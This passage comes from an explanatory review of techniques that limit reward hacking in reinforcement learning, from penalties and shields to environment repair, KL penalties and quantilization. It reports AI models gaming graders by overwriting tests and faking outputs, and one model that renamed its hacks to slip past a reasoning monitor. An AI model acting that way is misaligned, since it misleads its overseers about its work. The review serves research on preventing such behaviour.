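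The multiplier also reacts late. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares it to integral control, an engineering technique that responds to the sum of past errors. The sum keeps growing as long as the agent is over its limit, so the multiplier is highest just as the agent gets back within the limit. It then pushes the agent too far below the limit. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using a network to give each state its own multiplier can make this worse, because the network may also raise the penalty for safe states near a hazard.

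In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) penalize the policy before it violates the constraint. They add a barrier, a penalty that grows as the policy's expected cost approaches the limit. With the barrier's main setting at 10, the penalty rises at a rate of 0.1 per unit of cost when the policy is 1 unit inside its limit, 1 when it is 0.1 inside, and 10 when it is within 0.01 of the limit or over it. In their experiments, this markedly reduced violations. The barrier is still a fixed penalty, but it depends on how close the policy is to its limit.

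### Comparisons in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues saw "a need for stronger and/or better-tuned algorithms" after their original Safety Gym tests in 2019 (quoted in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, 2025).

Six years later, the same methods still struggled on a successor to that benchmark. *SB-TRPO* (2025) tested a new method against several constrained ones. A Lagrangian version of PPO, a standard training algorithm, often ended with poor reward, poor safety or both. CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy, were safer on some of the harder tasks but often earned negative rewards. The new method did better, though no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks.

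Massiani and colleagues cite a finding that penalty methods outperformed CPO on Safety Gym. In Ray and colleagues' tests, the methods that stayed closer to their limits than CPO were Lagrangian, so their penalties changed during training. Those results support adaptive penalties but provide little evidence about fixed ones.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared four methods on a Safety Gym task where a robot drives to a goal among hazards, which they changed so that the first collision ended the episode. They ran each method ten times: TRPO with a fixed penalty of 1 per collision, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, CPO, and TRPO with their Minmax penalty, which the agent estimates from its highest and lowest state values. The first three methods all learned to earn high returns while still colliding often. With the Minmax penalty, the robot collided far less, though its returns were lower.

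The change to the task makes it harder to tell how much of this was due to the constrained methods themselves. Nangue Tasse and colleagues gave them a limit of zero in the main comparison, which was the best setting they found and has the same aim as the Minmax penalty. But if each collision has a cost of 1, an episode that ends at the first collision can have a cost of at most 1, whereas the original task allows up to 1,000 steps in hazards. A robot that collides in half its episodes has an average cost of 0.5, so its multiplier rises 50 times more slowly than that of a robot with an average cost of 25, if both use the same step size. Nangue Tasse and colleagues took their constrained methods from Ray and colleagues' code, which was written for the original task, so the multiplier may have risen too slowly in the changed one.

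They also ran the altered task with Ray and colleagues' cost limit of 25. An episode's cost could not exceed 1, so the constraint had no effect, and this version can't show whether constrained methods work.

In the original task, the robot continues after a collision. The Minmax robot had fewer violations than the others but struggled to reach its goals. The constrained robots were again allowed 25 units of cost per episode, so their higher number of violations doesn't mean that they failed. The Minmax theory covers only unsafe states that end the episode.

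The fixed penalty of 1 was clearly too small in the altered task, and the Minmax rule produced a working penalty without tuning. But the Minmax penalty also changes during training as the agent revises its estimates. The experiment compares two ways of adapting a penalty and doesn't include a well-tuned fixed one.

### Language models

Language-model training often subtracts from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. This removes much of the theoretical case against fixed penalties. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that, for any fixed weights, the best policy then has an explicit formula. This policy is unique, so the ties in the earlier examples disappear.

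Suppose a hack earns 1 more than an honest answer, the reference policy hacks half the time, and the charge has a weight of 0.1. If the designer subtracts p for each hack, the best policy hacks with a probability h given by

log(h / (1 − h)) = (1 − p) / 0.1.

| Penalty p | Share of hacks |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 88% |
| 1.0 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 12% |
| 1.3 | 5% |
| 1.4 | 2% |

A fixed penalty can now produce any rate of hacking above zero, and a designer who tolerates 5 percent needs a penalty of about 1.3. The designer still has to find this number, which depends on the value of the hack and the weight of the charge. In practice, a neural network may not reach the best policy, so constrained methods still alternate between training the model and updating the multiplier. The main advantage of the optimistic method is that its last policy provably converges, so the designer doesn't have to average over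 earlier ones.

Several recent methods use a multiplier to limit the length of a model's answers, which is easy to measure exactly. *LACONIC* (2026) keeps the standard update for the multiplier but changes the cost on which it trains the model. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026) includes a careful set-up for comparing different ways of weighting rewards in a model that answers questions about videos. One version replaces the fixed weight on length with a multiplier λ that starts at 1, cannot exceed 5, and changes after each step by

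0.01 × (average length − target) / target.

If answers are 20 percent too long, λ rises by only 0.002 per step and needs 500 steps to go from 1 to 2. In a short run, the starting value may therefore matter almost as much as a fixed weight would. The update uses length instead of the brevity reward because that reward is the same for all answers below the target, so it doesn't reflect how far below the target an answer is.

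The researchers adjusted the target to 2,500 tokens, which brought this version's answers within a few percent of the length produced by their own method. The two methods then differed only in accuracy. The Safety Gym comparisons lack this control. When one method is safer and another earns more reward, the difference may reflect how much risk each was set to allow rather than how well it trains.

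An earlier method, Safe RLHF, trained language models to be helpful while an adaptive multiplier limited harmful answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the multiplier with a fixed weight on a rectified penalty, which is zero until the measured harm passes a threshold and then grows with the excess.

The toy task shows why rectifying the penalty can help. If a policy's average cost is J laps, its return is 10 + J/2. An ordinary penalty of p per lap changes this to 10 + (1/2 − p)J, which is highest either at no laps or at circling for ever. If the designer instead penalises only the average cost above the limit of 1, the return is highest at exactly J = 1 for any p over 0.5, so the designer can set p higher than necessary without changing the result. Ramirez and colleagues exempt this kind of penalty from their criticism because it acts on the violation and not on the cost itself.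 The drawback is that the algorithm has to measure the policy's average cost, since a reward for a single step cannot express the penalty.

On reward hacking itself, Beigi and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, gave neither a tuned fixed penalty nor a multiplier a clear advantage.

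## When can the bad state be made unreachable?

Sometimes a designer can remove the forbidden action. If the agent in the toy task cannot circle, it can only finish, and its return is 10 regardless of the discount factor or the reward for a lap. The designer has no penalty to set, and the agent never collects reward for a lap, even early in training. But the designer has to know which actions to remove in which states, and has to leave at least one action available in each.

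### Action masking

A policy network usually gives every action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Action masking replaces each forbidden action's score with a huge negative number before softmax is applied. In an example from *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020), four actions each score 1, so the agent picks each with a probability of 0.25. Masking the third action changes its score to −100,000,000, which lowers its probability to practically 0 and raises the others to 0.33 each.

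The mask also affects what the agent learns. Suppose the agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update raises the first action's score by 0.75 and lowers each of the others by 0.25. With the mask, it raises the first score by 0.67, lowers the other two permitted actions' scores by 0.33 each, and leaves the forbidden action's score unchanged, so training neither encourages nor discourages the forbidden action.

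Huang and Ontañón compared masking with penalties in a simple strategy game, where an agent earns a reward of 40 by harvesting the resources near its base. To give an order, the agent must select a square with a unit it commands. Usually only two squares qualify, so a random choice is valid 12.5 percent of the time on the smallest map and 0.35 percent on the largest. The table shows average returns over four runs.

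| Map | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 | Mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 40 | 17.4 |

On the larger maps, most of the penalised agents stopped selecting invalid squares, but they also harvested almost nothing. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) offers an explanation. A network uses the same features in many states, so training that makes an action less likely where it is invalid also makes it less likely in states the agent hasn't visited yet, where it may be valid. The invalid orders in this game earned nothing, so the experiment shows how penalties can hold back exploration but doesn't test how well they deter a hack that earns reward.

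Masking suits actions that are always wrong. For example, Osei could have removed the cleaning robot's option to cover dirt with a rug. But picking up dirt is wrong only when too few steps remain to deliver it, so the designer needs to know what can happen next to forbid it at the right moments.

### Shielding

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, both supplied by the designer, to compute which actions to block. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "in the next step". The resulting program, called a shield, stands between the agent and the environment.

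The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. It must never overflow or run dry, and after the agent opens or closes the inlet valve, the valve must stay that way for three seconds. According to the model, between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out at all times. Opening the valve could therefore add 6 litres before the agent may close it again, so the shield blocks opening above 93 litres. Closing it could lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. Within these limits, the agent can learn the most energy-efficient behaviour, and the designer doesn't have to know how energy use depends on the water level.

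To find which actions to block, an algorithm works backwards from the states that break the rule, as in the earlier search for states that lead to a hack. The algorithm treats the task as a game against the environment, which can produce any outcome the model allows, so it discards a state if every action there could lead to a discarded state. The remaining states are a worst-case version of the viability kernel. Each has at least one action that leads only to remaining states, so an agent that starts in one never runs out of permitted actions. Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield blocks an action only if taking it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. The game for the water tank had 602 states, and building the shield took under a second.

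The model needs no probabilities, but it must include everything that can happen. If the inflow could reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the tank. The worst-case approach also fails when every action carries some risk, however small, because then no state counts as safe.

A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or replace a forbidden action afterwards. If the shield replaces an action, the designer must decide whether to penalize the agent for the rejected action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the only agent that found the best route submitted three actions in order of preference and received no penalty for rejected ones. In another test, a simulated car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded car never crashed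 and learned faster.

For Osei's robot, the shield's model would need to include the distance to the bin and the number of steps left. The shield would then block late pickups and, once the robot was carrying dirt, any detour that would make it miss the deadline. The robot would still have to learn that delivering dirt earns reward, but tricks would no longer compete with delivery.

### Correcting continuous actions

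A motor command can take infinitely many values, so a designer can't list the forbidden ones. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, instead change the agent's chosen action by the smallest amount that keeps a measured quantity, such as a temperature or a position, within its limit. Let c be the current value of the quantity, C the limit and a the chosen action. A network learns g, which measures how strongly each part of the action changes the quantity in one step, so the predicted next value is c + g·a. If that exceeds C, the corrected action is

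a* = a − g × (c + g·a − C) / (g·g).

Suppose a robot at position 0.85 must not go past 0.9, and each unit of velocity moves it by 0.1 per step. At a velocity of 1 it would reach 0.95. The fraction is 0.05/0.01 = 5, so the corrected velocity is 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which takes the robot exactly to 0.9.

The designer must supply the quantity, its limit and records of single steps, which Dalal and colleagues collected from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. The formula also assumes that some action satisfies the limits and that at most one limit matters at a time. It looks only one step ahead, so a vehicle with a lot of momentum could already be moving too fast to stop when the first correction comes. Dalal and colleagues allowed for this by setting the limits slightly inside the real walls.

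Agents with corrected actions never crossed a boundary in ten runs of each of four tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship. When agents were instead penalised for coming close to the walls, a substantial share of episodes still ended in a violation at each of the six penalty-zone widths tested. In the spaceship tasks, only the agents with corrected actions learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting a wall, which ended the episode.

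### Repairing the training environment

A language model acts by writing text and commands, and there are far too many of these to check in advance. The training method in *IQuest-Q1* (2026) includes something close to a shield. In some environments, a program intercepts the model's commands before they run and blocks those that match rules based on earlier hacks. The model receives an explanation and can try another approach.

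Designers can also change the environment so that a hack no longer works. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, the model could overwrite the function that ran its tests. If the grader copied only the solution into a separate sandbox and ran its own tests there, the model could still write a fake test function, but doing so would not increase its reward.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured the effect of such repairs on 13 models working through multi-step tasks. Moving the grader out of the models' reach and making its checks stricter cut the share of runs with hacking from 6.5 to 3.8 percent. Removing files the task didn't require cut it to 4.1 percent. Combining these repairs with verification of each step and randomised intermediate results cut it to 0.8 percent. The models completed 82.8 percent of tasks, compared with 83.2 percent before the repairs. But Thaman didn't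 train the models in these environments, and training gives a model many more chances to find another way to hack.

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) repaired environments while training Qwen3-4B on 256 coding tasks. The tasks had eight kinds of weakness, such as editable tests or answers left in a readable file. When a detector found signs of a hack, the answer kept its reward, but a larger model wrote a repair for the environment. The repair took effect only if it left the task description unchanged, made the hack fail, and still let known good solutions pass. They then copied successful repairs to similar tasks.

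The table compares this method with others. The last two columns show results on 120 new, unrepaired tasks, and the final column gives the share of these tasks that the model solved honestly in at least one of eight attempts.

| Method | Hacks during training | Hacks on new tasks | New tasks solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| No reward for flagged answers | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
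| Dropping flagged answers | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Repairs before training only | 37.2% | 84.7% | 20.8% |
| Repairs before training, copied to similar tasks | 0.05% | 0.3% | 41.7% |
| Repairs during training, copied to similar tasks | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |

Repairs made before training only, without copying, fixed just nine tasks because the untrained model exposed few of the weaknesses. Lu and colleagues ran each set-up once, so the smaller differences in the last column could be due to chance, but chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between 21.7 and 46.7 percent. Penalties and screening also stopped nearly all the hacking here, because the detector was accurate.

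The main advantage of repair over a penalty is that false alarms do less harm. Under the penalty, honest answers that ran slowly lost their reward, and this happened more than ten times as often as a real hack. With repair, a false alarm only starts an attempt to write a patch. A patch that made an honest answer fail would normally make the known good solutions fail too, so the checks would reject it. In two runs, they rejected the patches from all 448 false alarms. The model also had no immediate reason to disguise a hack, because hacks kept their reward until the repair. In a separate run, Lu and colleagues penalised hacks using a monitor that read the model's reasoning. The model learned to describe copying stored answers as "cache preheating", and soon the monitor caught fewer than 1 percent of hacks.

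### Routes that remain open

If the designer of the toy task removes only the first loop, the agent can still take the second, which is worth 18. Real environments can have many such loops. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to set up a virtual display. Agents passed the task's checks with fake software packages, a fake process, or a fake program that printed the expected screen sizes. Blocking one of these tricks would have left the other two.

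Zeng and colleagues moved the graders of 102 computer tasks into a separate sandbox. GPT-5.6-Luna then alternated between searching each task for remaining hacks and repairing them, for up to 15 rounds. Finally, they asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to cheat. The table shows how often it succeeded and how often it solved the tasks when asked to work honestly.

| Environment | Honest success | Cheating, no help | Cheating, with known hacks | Cheating, with the grader's code |
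|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate grader | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After repeated repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| After repeated repairs without checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Isolating the grader stopped most of the known hacks, but it hardly hindered a model that could read the grader's code. After all the repairs, such a model still cheated successfully in most attempts. Repairs also need checking. When Zeng and colleagues accepted them without testing whether honest solutions still passed (last row), cheating became slightly harder, but the honest success rate fell by 20 percentage points. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* also recommends running the hack against the repaired tests instead of asking a model whether the repair blocks it.

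Isolation can't prevent hacking when the tests are too weak. Jiang and colleagues made the test file read-only in some of their tasks, but the model could still print the expected outputs. Lu and colleagues trained on 32 tasks that were fully locked down but checked only two or three examples each, and 22.3 percent of answers were hacks. In one task, the example inputs were 3 and 7, and the right answer for both was 1. The model returned 1 for every number of the form 2ᵏ − 1, which is wrong for 15. Lu and colleagues then generated more inputs and added tests for those on which answers that had passed the existing tests disagreed. This cut hacking to 2.1 percent.

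Developers of large models therefore keep repairing environments during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports merging 305 fixes into 114 collections of environment code during the run, despite an audit beforehand. One public environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another contained the correct fix in the project's history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a "hack agent" that tries known hacks in each prepared environment and searches for new ones.

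### When the barrier is gone

An agent trained with a mask may never learn to avoid the forbidden action, because training doesn't change that action's score. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training on the largest map, the agent selected invalid squares about 150 times in an episode of at most 200 steps. It still earned far more than the penalised agents. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise say that a shield that replaces actions must stay in place after training. Even if the agent receives a penalty for each rejected choice, its final policy may include unsafe actions.

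A model can learn more from a repaired environment than from a mask, because it can still attempt the hack and find that it fails. The failed attempt scores below any honest answer that passes, so training discourages it. This may be why Lu and colleagues' model didn't hack on the 120 new tasks, where hacks still worked. The repairs were less effective when Lu and colleagues began them after a model had already learned to hack. Hacking on the training tasks fell from 88.3 percent to zero within two steps, but after 80 steps of training the model still hacked in 85.7 percent of its attempts at the unrepaired tasks.

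## Can hacking be limited without naming the bad states?

A designer can also limit how far or how hard the agent pursues the proxy reward, without saying which behaviour counts as hacking. This can help against hacks that nobody has foreseen. The designer usually needs a reference policy that rarely hacks, and a proxy that tracks the true reward as long as the agent behaves much like that policy. The designer then decides how far the agent may depart from the reference policy, or at what score it should stop. Such limits restrict real improvements as well as hacks, because they don't distinguish between the two.

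### The KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model on the scores of a reward model. The KL penalty is the charge, mentioned earlier, for moving away from a reference policy. From the reward for each answer y, developers subtract

β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model writes y, π_ref(y) is the same probability for the reference policy, and β is a weight. If the trained model is ten times as likely to write an answer, it loses 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

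Suppose a hack earns 1 more than any other answer, and the reference policy hacks with probability h₀. The best policy under the penalty then hacks with a probability h given by

log(h / (1 − h)) = log(h₀ / (1 − h₀)) + 1/β.

| β | h₀ = 0.1% | h₀ = 10% | h₀ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 45% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 23% | 73% |

A weight of 0.5 works well if the reference policy almost never hacks, but no weight brings hacking below the reference policy's rate. The weight limits honest improvements just as much as hacks. If a better honest method earns 1 more reward and the reference policy uses it once in 1,000 answers, a weight of 0.5 keeps the trained model from using it more than 0.7 percent of the time.

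Developers can also cap the KL divergence and let a multiplier adjust β, as in the Lagrangian method. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical study of training on automatically checked answers, points out that staying close to a reference policy limits how much the model changes but not in which direction. The cap guarantees a low probability of hacking only if both the cap and the reference policy's hacking rate are small. With a cap of 0.1, for example, the hacking rate could rise from 1 percent to 8 percent, or from 50 percent to 72 percent.

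A KL penalty may do little more than stop training early. In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They found that the penalty didn't change how much gold reward the trained model earned at a given distance from its starting point.

### Recent tests of the KL penalty

Tests on language models in 2026 show that the penalty can limit learning as well as hacking. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks without any such limit exploited the grader in 49.8 percent of its answers when given the same kind of system prompt as in training. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the hacking but left accuracy within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's, so the model gained little from training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) criticizes limits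 on the probability of each token for the same reason.

In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a KL penalty suppressed hacking. Raising the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.3 removed this benefit and reduced accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. The penalty kept the model close to the reference policy's mix of honest and dishonest answers among those the checker accepts. It helps only when that mix is more honest than the one training would otherwise reach.

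*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the model hardly affect its reward, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty in RLHF. It also kept models from focusing too much on the format of their answers in one kind of maths training, and from hacking an AI judge in another.

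Resetting the reference policy during training also led to flatter regions and more accurate rewards. However, each reset replaces the reference with a newer model, so the designer no longer limits the total distance from the original model.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's parameters change direction much more in runs with hacking than in clean runs. They therefore removed the part of each update that lay outside the directions of a clean reference. In maths training, this delayed the use of shortcuts and better preserved performance.

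### Comparing visits instead of actions

The KL penalty compares the actions that two policies would choose in the same state. In a long task, policies that make nearly identical choices can still end up in very different states. Suppose an agent can slip from a good state into a bad one and never return. If the reference policy slips with a probability of 0.1 percent per step and the trained policy with 0.2 percent, the KL divergence is only about 0.0004 per step. Over 1,000 steps, though, the chance of having slipped is 63 percent for the reference policy and 86 percent for the trained policy.

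Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a similar example to prove that almost no kind of penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. They propose comparing occupancy measures instead. A policy's occupancy measure, μ, is the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action.

They also define reward hacking differently from Skalse and colleagues, whose definition makes nearly every proxy hackable. A proxy is r-correlated if its rewards have a positive correlation r with the true rewards over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. In a traffic simulator, self-driving cars trained to maximise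 average speed blocked the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could move freely, and the cars stuck on the ramps had extremely long commutes.

For any policy that stays within the states and actions the reference policy sometimes visits, Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

gain in true reward / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under that policy. The distance χ² (chi-squared) is the average of μ_π/μ_ref over the trained policy's visits, minus 1. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r². A policy can exploit the remainder only by visiting some states more often than the reference policy does, and χ² limits how much it can gain that way.

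The designer therefore trains the agent on the proxy return minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²). If a policy scores higher than the reference policy on this measure, its true reward is also higher.

In the toy task, suppose the reference policy has a 10 percent chance of circling on each visit to A and otherwise finishes. With γ = 0.95, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is over 0.999. An agent that circles forever spends 181 times as large a share of its time on laps as the reference policy does, so χ² is 180.

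| Policy | Proxy return | Charge for distance | Proxy return minus charge | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 10 | 0.11 | 9.89 | 10 |
| Reference policy | 10.06 | 0 | 10.06 | 9.94 |
| Circle for ever | 20 | 19.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The penalty prevents endless circling, but the agent now does best by copying the reference policy exactly, including its occasional laps. Finishing at once would be slightly better, but the proxy doesn't reward a change in that direction. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there are tasks where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. The bound also doesn't cover an improvement that requires visiting a state the reference policy never visits.

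Chi-squared divergence penalises unusual behaviour more heavily than KL divergence. If the agent visits a state 100 times as often as the reference policy, each visit counts as 4.6 in the KL average but 99 in the chi-squared average. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate these ratios in large tasks by training a second network to distinguish the agent's visits from the reference policy's.

They tested the method in five environments. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political damage some decisions cause, and in the insulin task, it weights the price of insulin above the patient's health. The chatbot learns from a small reward model, while a larger one supplies the true reward. The last environment is the tomato-watering grid described earlier. The table shows median true rewards over five runs, with the traffic and insulin rewards given in thousands.

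| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse caused by training on the proxy alone. In the insulin task, only the penalty that compares visits brought a real improvement over the reference policy. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step barely changes its action probabilities, but over time the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range. In the pandemic task, staying close to the reference policy limited the agent to about a tenth of the improvement that training on the true reward made possible.

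For a chatbot that writes one answer per prompt, comparing visits is the same as comparing answers, so only the choice between χ² and KL matters. Laidlaw and colleagues expect comparing visits to give different results from comparing answers for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

Laidlaw and colleagues also object that constraints only move the specification problem, but the objection partly applies to their own method. The designer can measure σ_proxy directly but needs some true rewards to estimate r. The table also shows results for the best of several weights for each penalty, and choosing that weight requires measuring the true reward.

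### Stopping where the proxy stops helping

A designer who can sometimes measure true quality can find the score at which the proxy becomes misleading. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call this the proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a language model, to continue everyday conversations. One part of the reward measured how closely the wording of its reply matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they averaged several other measures of the text's quality and variety.

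To find the proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues trained models on one part of the reward at a time, with no KL penalty, and measured quality during training. Quality rose and then fell in both cases. But the two parts are correlated, so the best score for one depends on the score for the other. They therefore fitted a surface to the data from all ten runs, with the two scores as coordinates and quality as the height, and used its highest point as a joint target.

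The version that performed best at the end of training looks for

the policy closest to π_ref, subject to J_k(π) = θ_k for each part k of the reward,

where J_k is the expected return from that part and θ_k its proxy point. The two parts of the reward have become constraints, and closeness to the reference policy has become the goal. Each multiplier can range from −1 to 1. When a score passes its target, its multiplier can fall below zero, and the model then loses reward for raising that score further.

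This version produced better text than ordinary training with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues had also spent ten runs tuning those weights. It was also more stable when they trained three times as long. With targets 10 percent too low, quality rose faster at first but ended lower. Targets 10 percent too high let the model raise the scores past the point where they were useful.

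They also searched for the targets within a single run of twice the usual length, using an optimiser that adjusted the targets based on measured quality. This gave good results with much less computation, although one search ended at a target that was only locally optimal. The search may also have been easy, because there were only two targets and the range of reachable pairs was small.

All these versions need some access to the true measure. If the designer used a flawed measure, such as a larger reward model with the same blind spots, the fall in quality might not appear and the target would be too high. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned reward model. It repeated the search several times against a gold model and kept the most conservative target.

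### A ceiling on the reward

A simpler approach is to make very high scores worth hardly more than good ones. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the reward model's score r with

1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))),

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. They call the method Preference As Reward (PAR), because the result is the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the new answer. An answer as good as the reference earns 0.5. A lead of 2 earns 0.88, a lead of 4 earns 0.98 and a lead of 6 earns 0.998. Raising the lead from 0 to 2 therefore adds 0.38, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. With a KL penalty as well, such a small gain may not be worth the extra distance from the reference policy.

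Fu and colleagues noticed that several training methods began to produce hacking once the score passed about 6. They suggest that high scores are less reliable, and that large rewards make it harder for the critic to learn to predict returns, which leads to overly aggressive updates.

They trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, for one pass through a set of prompts. The table gives its win rate against the model before reinforcement learning, as judged by another language model and adjusted for answer length. The last column uses the checkpoint that did best on a separate test set.

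| Reward | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped around its running average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

Clipping presumably failed because the running average rises with the model's scores, which raises the ceiling too. When Fu and colleagues doubled the length of training, PAR kept its high win rate but rescaling did not.

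At their best checkpoints, however, all the methods did about equally well. A designer who knew when to stop training would not need a ceiling on the reward, so PAR's advantage is that it makes the timing less important. Fu and colleagues consider hacking unavoidable if training goes on long enough, but they saw no hacking with GRPO, a training method without a critic, even with the reward unchanged.

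A ceiling on reward helps when hacks earn more than honest answers can, as in METR's examples of impossibly high scores. It helps much less when a hack earns the same as an honest solution. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, no answer could earn more than 3.5, but the model still learned to overwrite the tests because it couldn't solve many of the problems honestly.

### Quantilization

Quantilization limits how much more often the agent may take any given action than the reference policy does. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the method, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the reference policy takes them. With q = 1 it imitates the reference policy,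 and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring action that the reference policy ever takes.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the formal guarantee. If the reference policy takes action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(a)/q. If the harm that the proxy doesn't measure averages at most k under the reference policy, it averages at most k/q under the quantilizer.

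Suppose the reference policy hacks once in 1,000 actions and every hack has a very high proxy reward. Choosing from the top tenth of actions by proxy reward raises the hacking rate to 1 percent, choosing from the top hundredth raises it to 10 percent, and choosing from the top thousandth raises it to 100 percent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. The designer can trust the heap without trusting any single apple, but still has to estimate the likely harm and decide how much risk to accept.

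Taylor also proved that quantilization earns the most proxy reward of any rule that never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy. *When to use quantilization* explains why this limit is needed. If an agent makes one action much more likely than the reference policy does, then in the worst case all the hidden harm lies in that action. An agent that always takes the single action with the best mix of proxy reward and similarity to the reference policy still has this problem.

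The guarantee assumes that actions can be much worse than the proxy suggests but not much better. Otherwise, great hidden good from some of the reference policy's actions could offset great hidden harm from others, making its average look harmless. A quantilizer might then keep the harmful actions and drop the good ones. In Carey's version of the bound, if an action can do hidden good worth up to c, the guaranteed performance falls by a further c × (1 − q)/q, or 9c for the top tenth. If there is no limit on either the good or the harm, only exact imitation of the reference policy has any guarantee.

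Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards by training networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. Agents trained only on the flawed reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers had higher true performance. On a hopping robot, imitating the top 1 percent of 3,835 demonstrations was clearly better than plain imitation, but on a car task and a pinball game the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The pinball game was the only task that met the assumptions of the guarantee, but it had just 380 demonstrations, so the top 1 percent contained about four.

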